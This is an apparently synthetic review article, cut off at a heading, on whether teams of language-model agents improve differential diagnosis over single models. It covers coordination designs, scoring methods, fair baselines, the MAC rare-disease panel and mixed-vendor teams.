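# Teams of language models for differential diagnosis, and how far their benchmark gains carry over to patients

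## Differential diagnosis, language-model agents and the steps from test case to patient

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Clinicians draw one up early and revise it as evidence arrives. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also produce these lists, and researchers have begun to have several models work on one case together, as doctors do when they confer. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, found 557 studies of medical systems that plan, use tools or work in teams. Most of that evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. A team's high score therefore doesn't establish whether the teamwork produced it or whether the team would do as well with real patients.

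### One case, three lists

A hypothetical 28-year-old woman has had pain in the lower right side of her abdomen for twelve hours. She feels nauseated and has no fever.

| New evidence | Ranked list |
|---|---|
| Her account of the pain | 1. appendicitis; 2. ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary); 3. ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb); 4. kidney stone |
| Last period seven weeks ago; positive pregnancy test | 1. ectopic pregnancy; 2. appendicitis; 3. ovarian torsion; 4. kidney stone |
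| Ultrasound: a pregnancy with a heartbeat inside the womb, and a swollen right ovary with little blood flow | 1. ovarian torsion; 2. appendicitis; 3. a second, ectopic pregnancy beside the normal one (very rare) |

Torsion stayed on the list, moving from second place to third and then to first. Ectopic pregnancy turned out to be the wrong diagnosis, but it was perhaps the most useful entry on the first list, because it can kill and it gave the doctor a reason to order the pregnancy test.

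The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) calls this narrowing refinement and the last stage verification, in which the clinician checks that the leading diagnosis accounts for the signs and symptoms and fits the patient's circumstances. Verification matters most before a risky step, which here would be surgery. The logic is roughly Bayesian, in that each finding raises or lowers the probability of each condition. *Transforming clinical reasoning* points out that clinicians mostly do this by rule of thumb rather than by calculation.

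### Agents, and how many models stand behind them

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, whose output other parts of a system use. The role is usually just text, such as an instruction to assess the case as a cardiologist. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that exchange outputs before the system gives one answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems by the number of separate reasoning loops, so a model that searches the web, runs code and criticises its own draft within one loop is still a single agent.

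According to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), most multi-agent systems run every agent on the same model and vary only the instructions, the tools and the agent's place in the workflow. A single agent can therefore play every role in turn within one conversation. The paper proves that its transcripts follow the same probability distribution as those of separate agents if the tools behave predictably, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible conversation, and both versions handle randomness in the same way. On seven benchmarks, none of them medical, the single agent performed about as well as the team.

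A "cardiologist" and a "neurologist" agent running on the same model share their training and probably many of their blind spots. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes agents that had specialist titles but produced the same generic medical knowledge. The agents in a mixed-vendor team run on models from different companies, so they at least start from different training.

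### Four ways to coordinate

Supervised discussion is the arrangement most like a hospital case conference. Doctor agents comment on the case and on one another's comments, while a supervisor agent steers the discussion and decides when it ends. In *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (2025), a manager agent picks the specialties relevant to a clinical note, creates an agent for each, and moderates their debate without joining it.

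Agents can also answer separately, with a program counting their votes. If they give ranked lists, the program can award each diagnosis points according to its rank, a method known as the Borda count. In self-consistency, the program asks one model the same question several times and takes the most frequent answer. Definitions differ on whether voting counts as teamwork. Kim and colleagues count independent agents as a multi-agent system, whereas *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) puts voting among the simpler methods that a communicating team has to beat.

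In a chain, each agent does one specialised step and passes its result to the next. Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, modelled one on hospital ranks. A resident agent lists three diagnoses, a senior resident agent cuts them to two, and an attending physician agent picks one. This design has a weakness, since no later agent can restore a diagnosis that an earlier one left out.

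Lastly, agents can keep fixed roles while working on a shared case. One might maintain the list of possible diagnoses, another look for evidence against them and a third propose the next test. An orchestrator, the program that decides which agent acts next, turns their outputs into one action. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested a small version for general-knowledge questions, with two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic feeding an agent that writes the final answer. Many systems combine the four approaches. The system in *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) has five specialist agents that propose diagnoses independently, argue over the pooled list and then vote.

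### How researchers score the answers

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis heads the list, and top-k accuracy is the share in which it is among the first k. The invented patient's first list counts as correct under top-3 but not top-1. The same system can look quite different on the two measures. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review covering diseases of the mouth and jaw, cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 80% of its outputs and specialists in 87%. The specialists ranked it first 82% of the time, compared with 62% for ChatGPT-4.

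Evaluators still have to decide what counts as correct, such as whether to accept "muscular dystrophy" when the patient has Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* accepted only exact matches, and acknowledges that this may undervalue answers that would have sent a patient to the right specialist. Almasoud gives 10 points for an exact match or synonym, 5 for a diagnosis in the same disease family and 0 for a miss, then converts the average to a percentage. A score of 50% could therefore mean that half the answers were exactly right and the rest were misses, or that every answer was only in the right disease family.

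Human graders can weigh near misses case by case and judge the whole list, but grading takes time and graders disagree to some extent. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* uses a typical scheme, sorting differentials from African primary care into strong, partial, seriously flawed and irrelevant. One serious flaw was failing to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Coarse scales can make models hard to tell apart because scores cluster at the top. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, all five models had a median of 5 out of 5 for the comprehensiveness of their differentials.

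The cheap alternative is to use a language model as judge, which receives the question, the system's answer, the reference answer and a written rubric, and returns a verdict. *AgentClinic*, a simulated clinic for testing medical agents, lists its use of such a judge as a possible limitation, and *MDIA* (2026) recommends using several judges after finding that scores varied between them. Almasoud's judge was GPT-5.1, the same model that ran the agents. Almasoud argues that any remaining bias is constant because the same judge scored every design. That holds only if the bias affects all designs equally, and a judge that accepts broad disease names too readily would still favour whichever team gave the broadest names.

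The discussion so far concerns finding one correct diagnosis. Producing a good differential is a separate task, and a system can succeed at either one and fail at the other. If a model had answered "ovarian torsion" from the woman's first few sentences and listed nothing else, it would have earned full marks for top-1 accuracy, but its answer would not have made a reader think of a pregnancy test. The opposite failure is a list of ten loosely plausible conditions, which does well on top-10 accuracy but gives the doctor little help in choosing what to do next.

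Coburn and colleagues score the list itself, using 570 short cases for which physicians had named two to seven plausible diagnoses. Recall is the share of the physicians' diagnoses that the system lists, and precision is the share of the system's diagnoses that the physicians named. If the physicians' list were the four conditions in the first row of the table, and a system listed appendicitis, ectopic pregnancy and gastroenteritis, its recall would be two out of four and its precision two out of three.

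None of these measures tests the reasons a system gives. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the answer. A persuasive medical argument may not be faithful, even when the diagnosis is right.

### From a written case to a patient's health

Tests also differ in how much of the diagnostic work people have done before the system starts. A vignette, a written case summary that gives all the relevant findings at once, leaves the least to do. For the woman above, the writer would put the missed period, the pregnancy test and the ultrasound in one paragraph and leave out most of what proved irrelevant.

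A hospital record adds the problems of real documentation, with findings scattered over many notes, repeated, missing or wrong. Researchers may still clean the data. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* started with 50 admission records and excluded three as flawed before scoring the diagnoses. A record also holds only what clinicians thought to look for, so it has no pregnancy test result if nobody ordered the test.

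In some tests, the tester holds a case file and reveals details only on request. The system sees a few opening lines and must choose what further information to request, so the test also covers which questions it asks, what its investigations cost and when it stops. A simulated patient, meaning a language model or actor who answers from a case file, adds conversation. The system must then ask questions in words a patient would understand and interpret vague replies.

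A real person can behave in ways that a script tends to leave out. She may not know that the date of her last period matters, may not remember it, or may not want to give it in front of her mother. She may also misread or ignore the advice she gets.

The last step is the effect on health, which here means whether she reached surgery while the ovary could still recover. A correct diagnosis can pass every earlier test and still not help the patient if it arrives too late or nobody acts on it. To detect an effect, researchers need to compare patients whose care involved the system with similar patients whose care did not, and follow both groups long enough to see the health outcomes.

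The order of these steps is not strict. Fan and colleagues use five levels and place studies of real past records above interactive simulations, because they rank studies by closeness to routine care. A simulated consultation requires more of the system but uses less realistic material. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) uses four tiers. E0 means no peer-reviewed evaluation, E1 simulation or early observation without effects on patients, E2 a prospective study in clinical work, and E3 a randomised or similar trial that shows outcomes relevant to patients. The paper catalogues 29 healthcare agents, many of them administrative, and places none above E1.

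### What a fair baseline requires

A baseline is the simpler system against which researchers measure a gain. For a team of agents, the obvious baseline is a single model, which should be the same one the agents use. Otherwise, the whole gain may come from the team using a newer or larger model.

The instructions need equal care, because they can matter more than the architecture. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested single models and teams with the same two sets of instructions, the second based on clinical guidelines. With the first set, the small model Qwen-8b had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.557 alone and 0.376 as a team. With the guideline set, it scored 0.520 alone and 0.594 as a team. A study that used only one of the sets would therefore have found either that the team was much worse than the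 single model or that it was clearly better, depending on the set.

Computing effort is the hardest thing to match. Five agents that talk for three rounds make 15 model calls where a single model makes one, and the agents also have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent answers from one model would use as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a debate:

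k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the fraction of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents and three rounds, the formula gives 15 + 40r. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, on general exam questions, such a debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers and got 56.7% of the questions right. A vote over 16 separate answers used fewer tokens and got 58.1% right, though the difference is within the noise.

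A gain can therefore be credited to coordination only if the baseline used at least as much computation as the team. A baseline that used no more computation than the team is enough to rule such a gain out. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-read nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the baseline could sample several answers. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion is weak evidence about the wider literature, but it does show how much a team's apparent advantage can depend on the choice of baseline.

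Some gains hold up against repeated sampling. Coburn and colleagues gave their single model 35 attempts per case, to match five agents over seven rounds, and its recall was still lower than the team's. They also ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. One agent went through the seven-round procedure alone, and its recall was 5.4 percentage points lower than the plain single model's, while its precision was 10.7 points higher. So the procedure by itself does not explain the team's better recall. However, the comparison matches the number of attempts and not the number of tokens, and agents that read a shared list and one another's objections probably use more tokens per turn than a model that reads only a short vignette.

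There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion when all agents have the same facts. Let Y be the correct diagnosis, C the full case and M the messages that agents write from it. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I(Y;C) is the amount of information C carries about Y. Messages can lose information about the diagnosis but cannot add any, and Tran and Kiela conclude that an ideal reader of the whole case would do at least as well as one who saw only the messages. But real models overlook details in long texts, so a team that divides up a long hospital record might still do better than a single model reading all of it.

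Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different pieces of evidence, an outside check separates good revisions from bad ones, or the agents run on different models whose errors differ. Copies of one model discussing the same vignette start with none of these, so any improvement has to come from the extra computation the discussion uses.

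## A panel of doctor agents with a supervisor, tested on 302 rare-disease cases

In the Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC) framework, copies of one model discuss a written case until they agree. Xi Chen and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, after testing it with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 302 cases of rare disease. The panel named the right disease far more often than GPT-4 did alone, and later studies have reused both the design and the cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are out of date. The cause of the gain still matters, because the same approach may or may not improve a newer model's results.

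There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and they are a hard test because no doctor sees many of them. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 70% of patients with one get at least one wrong or late diagnosis before the right one.

### How the panel reaches a diagnosis

The GPT-4 version of MAC has four doctor agents and a supervisor. Each doctor has its own area of knowledge or style of reasoning, according to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026).

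Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a later version with three doctors, based on the original, and published its full instructions in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, so the steps are easiest to follow there. The supervisor opens the discussion, and the patient's findings come with a request for the ten most likely diagnoses. The doctors then speak in a fixed order. Each reads the whole conversation so far, including the supervisor's latest comments, and posts a ranked list of ten diagnoses with brief reasons.

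The supervisor has instructions to challenge diagnoses where needed and to end the discussion only when all the doctors agree and have explored every possibility. It then writes the final list of ten. If the doctors haven't agreed after 13 turns, the program ends the conversation, a limit that Yuan and colleagues took from the original. If each message counts as a turn, the limit allows about three rounds for three doctors.

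In this version, unlike the original, all the doctors get the same instructions and have no specialties. The supervisor may not propose tests, although recommending them was part of the original panel's job.

In this arrangement, the second doctor reads the first one's list before writing its own, so the panel never collects independent opinions. If the first list leaves out the right disease, a later doctor has to think of it while reading a conversation about other diseases. Agreement is also a poor stopping rule, because the supervisor has nothing outside the conversation to check the agreed diagnosis against. Yuan and colleagues call one result the "consensus trap", in which a united but mistaken majority gradually overrides a doctor's initially correct diagnosis.

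### The first consultation and the follow-up

Chen's team took the 302 cases from published clinical reports covering 33 categories of rare disease, and tested each at two stages. Almasoud, who later reused the cases, describes the first-consultation version as containing the patient's basic details, medical history, physical examination and initial test results. The follow-up version gives the complete information. Spieser and colleagues report how often the diagnosis that each system called most likely was correct:

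| System | First consultation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 16.23% | 29.36% |
| GPT-4 alone | 19.65% | 37.86% |
| MAC panel | 34.11% | 53.86% |

The panel led GPT-4 by 14.5 percentage points at the first consultation and 16.0 at the follow-up, and both differences were statistically significant. The panel also did better on a looser measure, whether the right disease was among the possible diagnoses listed. At the first consultation, the panel listed the right disease in 48.12% of cases and GPT-4 did in 34.55%. The panel's figure rose to 67.88% at the follow-up.

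GPT-4 alone did slightly better with the full test results, getting 37.86% of the follow-up cases right, than the panel did at the first consultation, where it got 34.11% right. But in these written cases, real doctors had already chosen and run the tests. The panel was better at suggesting what to do next, with 78.26% of its test recommendations rated helpful against 58.17% of GPT-4's, but the study scored those recommendations only as text. No one ordered tests based on them, so they could not speed up a diagnosis or waste a patient's time.

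### Most of the gain was available without discussion

A single direct answer is a weak baseline, and Chen's team also tried three ways to improve a single model's answers. According to Spieser and colleagues, asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 27.81% at the first consultation. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, gave 32.01%. Self-consistency, which takes a vote over repeated answers, gave 32.45%.

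Self-consistency therefore gained 12.8 of the panel's 14.5 extra percentage points without any agent reading another's message. The remaining 1.7 points amount to five cases out of 302. A difference that small would be statistically significant only if the two methods had almost always succeeded and failed on the same cases.

The panel used more than 6,000 tokens, about fifty times the 118 used by a standard prompt. If the self-consistency baseline used fewer tokens than the panel, sampling more answers might have closed the five-case gap.

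In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this objection to MAC and similar medical systems. A team usually generates more text than a single model, works with longer contexts, follows different instructions and has an extra agent to combine the answers. Sometimes it can also look things up. Bokov and colleagues argue that a rigorous test would separate the effects of extra sampling, different roles, the method of combining answers and the exchange of messages. Comparing MAC with self-consistency addresses only some of these factors.

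They also doubt the agents' specialties, which most medical systems of this kind assign without special training or an outside check of competence. Studies of role instructions outside medicine have had mixed results.

### The same cases with GPT-5.1

Almasoud ran the first-consultation versions of all 302 cases on GPT-5.1, a much newer model though no longer a current one. The control was a single agent that named the most likely diagnosis straight away. Almasoud compared it with three teams:

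- The hierarchical team was the chain of resident, senior resident and attending physician described earlier.
- In the collaborative team, a pathologist, an internist and a radiologist agent analysed the case independently, and a chairman agent read the case and their three opinions before deciding.
- In the adversarial team, a proposer named a diagnosis, a critic argued against it, the proposer replied, and a judge decided.

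| Arrangement | Right disease named at any point | Accuracy score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | not measured | 48.5% | not measured |
| Hierarchical | 54.0% | 50.0% | 4.0 |
| Collaborative | 51.3% | 49.8% | 1.5 |
| Adversarial | 44.0% | 27.3% | 16.7 |

The 48.5% can't be compared directly with MAC's 34.11% because the accuracy score gives half credit for near misses. The gains within each study are easier to compare. MAC beat a single answer by 14.5 points, while the best of Almasoud's teams beat one by 1.5 points, equivalent to four or five exact matches in 302 cases. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Almasoud calls the improvement marginal and doubts that it justifies the extra computation for general screening.

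These results don't show that a better model has made MAC's discussion useless, because none of these teams is MAC. The chairman receives one answer from each specialist, and the specialists never reply to one another. A full discussion among GPT-5.1 agents might have produced a larger gain. But GPT-5.1 may find in one answer what GPT-4 needed several attempts to find, which would leave a panel less to add. Some of these published cases may also have been in GPT-5.1's training data, which would tend to raise every score in the table and shrink the differences between arrangements.

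The adversarial result is much too large to be noise. Almasoud had told the critic to find contradictory evidence however strong the diagnosis looked. The critic often produced a plausible alternative to a correct diagnosis, and the judge accepted it. When the critic had corrected a wrong diagnosis, the proposer's defence often persuaded the judge to return to it.

Almasoud calls the last column of the table the "reasoning gap" and uses it to estimate how often a team considered the right disease and then dropped it. A program searched the conversation for the exact name of the disease, whereas the judge of the final answer accepted synonyms and gave half credit for related diseases. This mismatch probably makes the gap too small, because half credit raises the accuracy score. The adversarial team must therefore have named the right disease and failed to settle on it in at least 16.7% of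 cases. But a disease counts as considered even if an agent names it only to dismiss it, so not all of these cases came close to a correct diagnosis.

The published protocol may contain part of the explanation. It lists the proposal, the critique and the rebuttal as the judge's material, but not the case itself. A judge given only these can weigh how convincing each argument sounds but can't check it against the patient's findings. Tran and Kiela's point about messages applies here, since the judge couldn't see anything the debaters left out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the attending physician's step in the hierarchical protocol mentions only the shortlist, and that team did no worse than the single agent.

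Debate lowered scores most where the diagnosis was easy. On allergic diseases, the single agent scored 10 out of 10 and the adversarial team scored 4. On childhood rheumatic diseases, the scores were 10 and 5. The other teams beat the single agent in some categories. On respiratory diseases, for example, the collaborative team scored 5.0 and the single agent scored 1.4. Almasoud suggests choosing the arrangement to suit the type of case, but the evidence for this is weak because the 33 categories average only nine cases each.

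### Panels of other recent models

Yuan and colleagues provide a closer test of MAC's conversation, since their agents do reply to one another. They used 498 rare-disease cases from a collection called RareBench and compared single models with panels of three copies:

| Model | Right disease first: alone | Right disease first: panel | Right disease in top ten: alone | Right disease in top ten: panel |
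|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 31.8% | 32.7% | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.6% | 36.6% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29.4% | 33.3% | 55.4% | 57.1% |

For two of the three models, discussion barely changed the first choice and made the list of ten slightly worse. The largest loss came on a subset of 88 cases, where Gemini alone listed the right disease in 70% of cases and the Gemini panel in only 59%. That is a serious drawback in a tool meant to stop doctors overlooking diagnoses. Yuan and colleagues suspect that identical agents reinforce one another's errors or drift away from a good first idea, and that removing the specialties may have made this worse.

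Claude did gain, but the supervisor in all these panels was o4-mini, and the supervisor writes the final list. The Claude panel scored 33.3%, only 1.5 points more than o4-mini alone. The same problem is more obvious on the 165 cases the researchers used from DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult case reports from medical journals. Gemini rose from 20.0% alone to 33.9% as a panel, and Claude from 19.4% to 32.7%, but o4-mini alone scored 32.1%. The panels may have improved mainly because a stronger model wrote the final list, rather than through discussion.

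A small extra experiment avoids this problem. On 40 of the hardest cases, Yuan and colleagues also tried Claude as the supervisor, which made the whole panel Claude. Claude alone had ranked the right disease first in one case and listed it in the top ten in 17. The all-Claude panel ranked it first in 11 cases and listed it in 18, so almost all of the improvement was in ranking. Forty cases are few, and the single model's one success is oddly low given how often the answer was on its list, but this is the best sign in these experiments that copies of a recent model can do better together than one alone. Panels that mixed models from different vendors did better than panels of copies, and the next section covers them.

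RareLens, a later system that shares some authors with MAC, combines models' answers without any conversation between them. Different models assess a patient separately, and a machine-learning program trained on earlier cases weights their answers. On 8,567 cases, GPT-5 alone ranked the right disease first in 57.1% at the first visit and 81.0% once test results were in. RareLens reached 65.5% and 88.4%, and it also beat simple rules for combining the answers, such as voting. The cases are different from MAC's, so GPT-5's score isn't an exact measure of progress since GPT-4. RareLens was also trained on similar cases, while GPT-5 working alone was not. The results still show that several models can improve on the best of them without discussing the case.

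Discussion may help more when the task is to write a full clinical report. Bokov and colleagues had eight recent models each write separate opinions in several clinical roles, then review and revise them into a joint report. The researchers calibrated a language-model judge against doctors' ratings of 110 cases, then used it to score the reports on 190 others. The joint reports scored higher than the main role's initial opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The largest improvements were in prioritizing the patient's problems, sticking to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently.

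Those reports also took more computation to produce, so Bokov and colleagues' objection to MAC applies to their own result. They found that the choice of model affected quality more than the report format did. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of the eight models, also needed the fewest rounds to reach agreement. This could mean that stronger models leave fewer errors for a discussion to fix, or only that they agree with themselves sooner.

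### An agent that looks for cognitive bias

Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a panel for a narrower purpose in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*. They tested whether discussion could correct the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors, such as anchoring (holding on to a first impression) and premature closure (ending the search too early).

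The researchers looked for published case reports whose authors blamed a misdiagnosis on such a bias, leaving out rare diseases. They used 15 of the 37 that qualified and added an unpublished case from a critical-care doctor's own experience, in case the published ones were in GPT-4's training data. Each case summary stopped where the real doctors had gone wrong. In one case, the doctors had put an older woman's cough and breathlessness down to heart failure when she had tuberculosis. She was taking infliximab for her arthritis, a drug that weakens the immune system.

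A junior resident agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, made the initial diagnosis. A second junior resident played devil's advocate, a role that Microsoft's diagnostic panel also uses, and a recorder agent summarized the discussion. One version of the team had only these three agents. Another added a specialist, and the last added a senior doctor with instructions to look for cognitive biases and keep the discussion open. The researchers tried a fifth agent, but it never participated much. After the discussion, the first junior resident named the most likely diagnosis and one alternative.

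Each version worked through the 16 cases five times, giving 80 answers per version. The initial diagnosis was wrong every time in all three versions. After discussion, one of the two final diagnoses was right in 51 answers (64%) for the three-agent team, 55 (69%) with the specialist and 61 (76%) with the senior doctor. Three human doctors worked through the same cases without discussion. Their first choice was right in 13 of 48 answers (27%), and either their first choice or an alternative was right in 23 (48%).

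The rise from 0% to 76% exaggerates how much the discussion helped. Ke and colleagues gave the first junior resident a tendency to make quick assumptions, so its score doesn't show how GPT-4 would do if asked normally. The scoring also became easier, because the first measurement allowed only one diagnosis and the second allowed two. In a case of thiamine deficiency, for example, the team ranked the right answer second in two of its five runs. Simply asking GPT-4 for two diagnoses would have been a much better baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

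The comparison between the three versions is fairer because all of them started with the same hasty resident. The version with the senior doctor gave ten more correct answers than the three-agent team. But the 80 answers come from only 16 cases, each run five times, so two cases changing from wrong to right in every run would account for the whole difference.

The choice of cases causes a more basic problem. Ke and colleagues included only cases in which doctors had made a mistake, and then set up an agent that made a mistake every time. An agent that always objected to the first diagnosis would therefore always have been right to object. Suppose p is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is right, g the share of wrong diagnoses that the discussion corrects, and h the share of right ones that it overturns. The change in accuracy is then:

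(1 − p)g − ph

In this study p was zero, so the second term was also zero and the experiment could not detect any harm. If the first diagnosis were right 90% of the time, discussion would raise accuracy only if it corrected wrong diagnoses at more than nine times the rate at which it overturned right ones. When Almasoud's critic debated a model that was right about half the time, the debate lowered the score by 21 points.

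## Teams of different companies' models against copies of one model

An agent can correct another agent only if it is right where the other is wrong. Copies of one model tend to misdiagnose the same patients, which is the main argument for building a team from several companies' models. Such teams have clearly outperformed their average member. They have outperformed their best member less consistently and by a smaller margin, and that member might have matched the team if it had answered several times.

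### What a vote gains, and what shared mistakes cost

Suppose three diagnosticians each name the right disease in 60% of cases and make their mistakes independently. A majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The vote is right in 64.8% of cases, 4.8 points more than the 60% each diagnostician gets alone. If the three repeat one shared judgement in half of all cases, voting doesn't help in that half. Overall accuracy is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 64.8% = 62.4%, which halves the gain to 2.4 points.

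Real groups can lose more than that. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI help were right 67.8% of the time. A majority vote over their separate answers raised accuracy to 70.5%, but it would have reached 75.6% if their mistakes had been independent. In terms of the example above, it was as if the participants had repeated a shared judgement in about two-thirds of cases.

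Copies of a language model have much more in common than people do. If the training text rarely linked a symptom to a rare disease, every copy has the same gap. Copies still give different answers, because their words are chosen partly at random and their instructions may differ, but this doesn't make them independent. Coburn and colleagues found that the errors of agents running on the same model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had a correlation of 0.69 when the agents had the same specialist role and 0.65 when they had different roles, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With Gemma 4, a newer model, different roles lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.64.

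Shared mistakes do a second kind of harm when there are many possible answers. Voting can improve accuracy on hard cases, even when each model is usually wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ. Suppose three independent models each put the right disease first 40% of the time. At least two of them will be correct in 35.2% of cases, and the correct answer wins those votes. In another 43.2% of cases, only one model is correct. If the wrong answers never coincide, these cases are three-way ties, and a random choice picks the correct answer a third of the time. The vote is then right in 0.352 + 0.432/3, or 49.6%, of cases, compared with 40% for a single model. But when models make the same mistake, they vote for the same wrong disease, and it can win.

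### Combining ranked lists

A simple rule for merging ranked lists gives each diagnosis 1/rank: one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. Here are three short lists:

| Rank | First list | Second list | Third list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Z | W | Y |

X scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2.00, Y scores ½ + 1 + ⅓ = 1.83, and Z scores ⅓ + 1 = 1.33. Each has one first place, so counting only first choices would give a tie. X wins because it is second on both other lists.

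The rule also partly protects a minority opinion. The ten places on a list are worth about 2.93 points in total, so three lists of ten are worth about 8.8 points, and no more than eight diagnoses can have at least one point each. A disease that one model ranks first therefore always finishes in the top eight of the merged list, even if the other two models leave it out, whereas a panel that talks until it agrees might drop it.

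### Physicians and models on 2,133 cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used this rule to combine physicians' lists with those of language models. They used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students solve teaching cases. Physicians supplied 40,762 differentials, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B supplied lists of five diagnoses. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) had merged models' lists for 200 cases from the same platform.

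To identify answers that named the same disease, a program first matched the 63,732 different phrases the physicians and models had written to 18,130 entries in a standard medical vocabulary. It then multiplied each model's points by a weight learned on one-fifth of the cases and tested the result on the rest. A model gained more weight for a correct answer when more of the others in its group were wrong. In a group of five, a model gained 0.8 if it alone was right and nothing if all five were right. The physicians shared a single weight because many had solved only a few cases.

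The five models' merged list had the right diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model's list did. It ranked that diagnosis first only about as often as the best single model did.

Adding physicians helped further. Even one physician improved every model's results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to people and models making different mistakes. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place, and a group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%.

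Physicians correctly diagnosed some of the cases that models missed, but both found some of the same cases hard. A physician listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. If their mistakes were independent, the two rates would be about the same. The models' first choices also matched one another's more often than they matched the physicians', and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. So models from five different companies still shared many mistakes, and a physician added more variety to the group than another company's model did.

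The groups existed only in the analysis, and the physicians never saw the models' lists, so the study doesn't show what a doctor would do with one. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in practice, because the platform's editors may leave out very common and very rare problems. The best model benefited least from a physician's help, and today's models are far stronger than those five.

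### Three companies' models in one conversation

Zöller's models never exchanged messages. In addition to the single models and panels of copies described in the previous section, Yuan and colleagues tested a panel whose three doctors were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the instructions, turn limit and o4-mini supervisor the same, so only the doctors' models changed.

Each RareBench case is a list of a patient's findings. The cases come in three sets: MME (40 cases, 17 diseases), HMS (88 cases, 39 diseases) and LIRICAL (370 cases, 252 diseases). For DiagnosisArena, Yuan and colleagues used only reports published in 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. All three models came out in 2025, so this may not have helped much.

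| Cases | Average of the three models alone | Best model alone | Best team of copies | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right disease first** | | | | |
| MME | 14.2% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| HMS | 43.6% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| LIRICAL | 31.4% | 36.2% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| DiagnosisArena | 23.8% | 32.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| **Right disease on the final list** | | | | |
| MME (top ten) | 39.2% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 65.0% |
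| HMS (top ten) | 73.9% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| LIRICAL (top ten) | 51.6% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 57.2% |
| DiagnosisArena (top five) | 35.8% | 46.1% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

The mixed team beat the average of its members in every row, by a wide margin in most, but its lead over the best member was smaller. On LIRICAL, by far the largest set, Gemini alone put the right disease first slightly more often than the team did. Across the three RareBench sets, the team put the right disease first in five more cases than Gemini, out of nearly 500, which could easily be chance. It had the right disease in its top ten in 25 more cases. As in Zöller's study, combining models mainly kept the right disease from being left off the list.

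The DiagnosisArena result is little evidence of whether mixing different companies' models helps. The mixed team put the right disease first in seven more cases than o4-mini alone, but a panel of three o4-mini copies did so in six more cases than o4-mini alone.

A mixed team may still be worth paying for even if its average lead is small, because it was never far behind the best option. Gemini was the best single model in most rows, but o4-mini was well ahead of it on DiagnosisArena, so a hospital choosing one model in advance could have chosen badly.

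#### The judge and the supervisor

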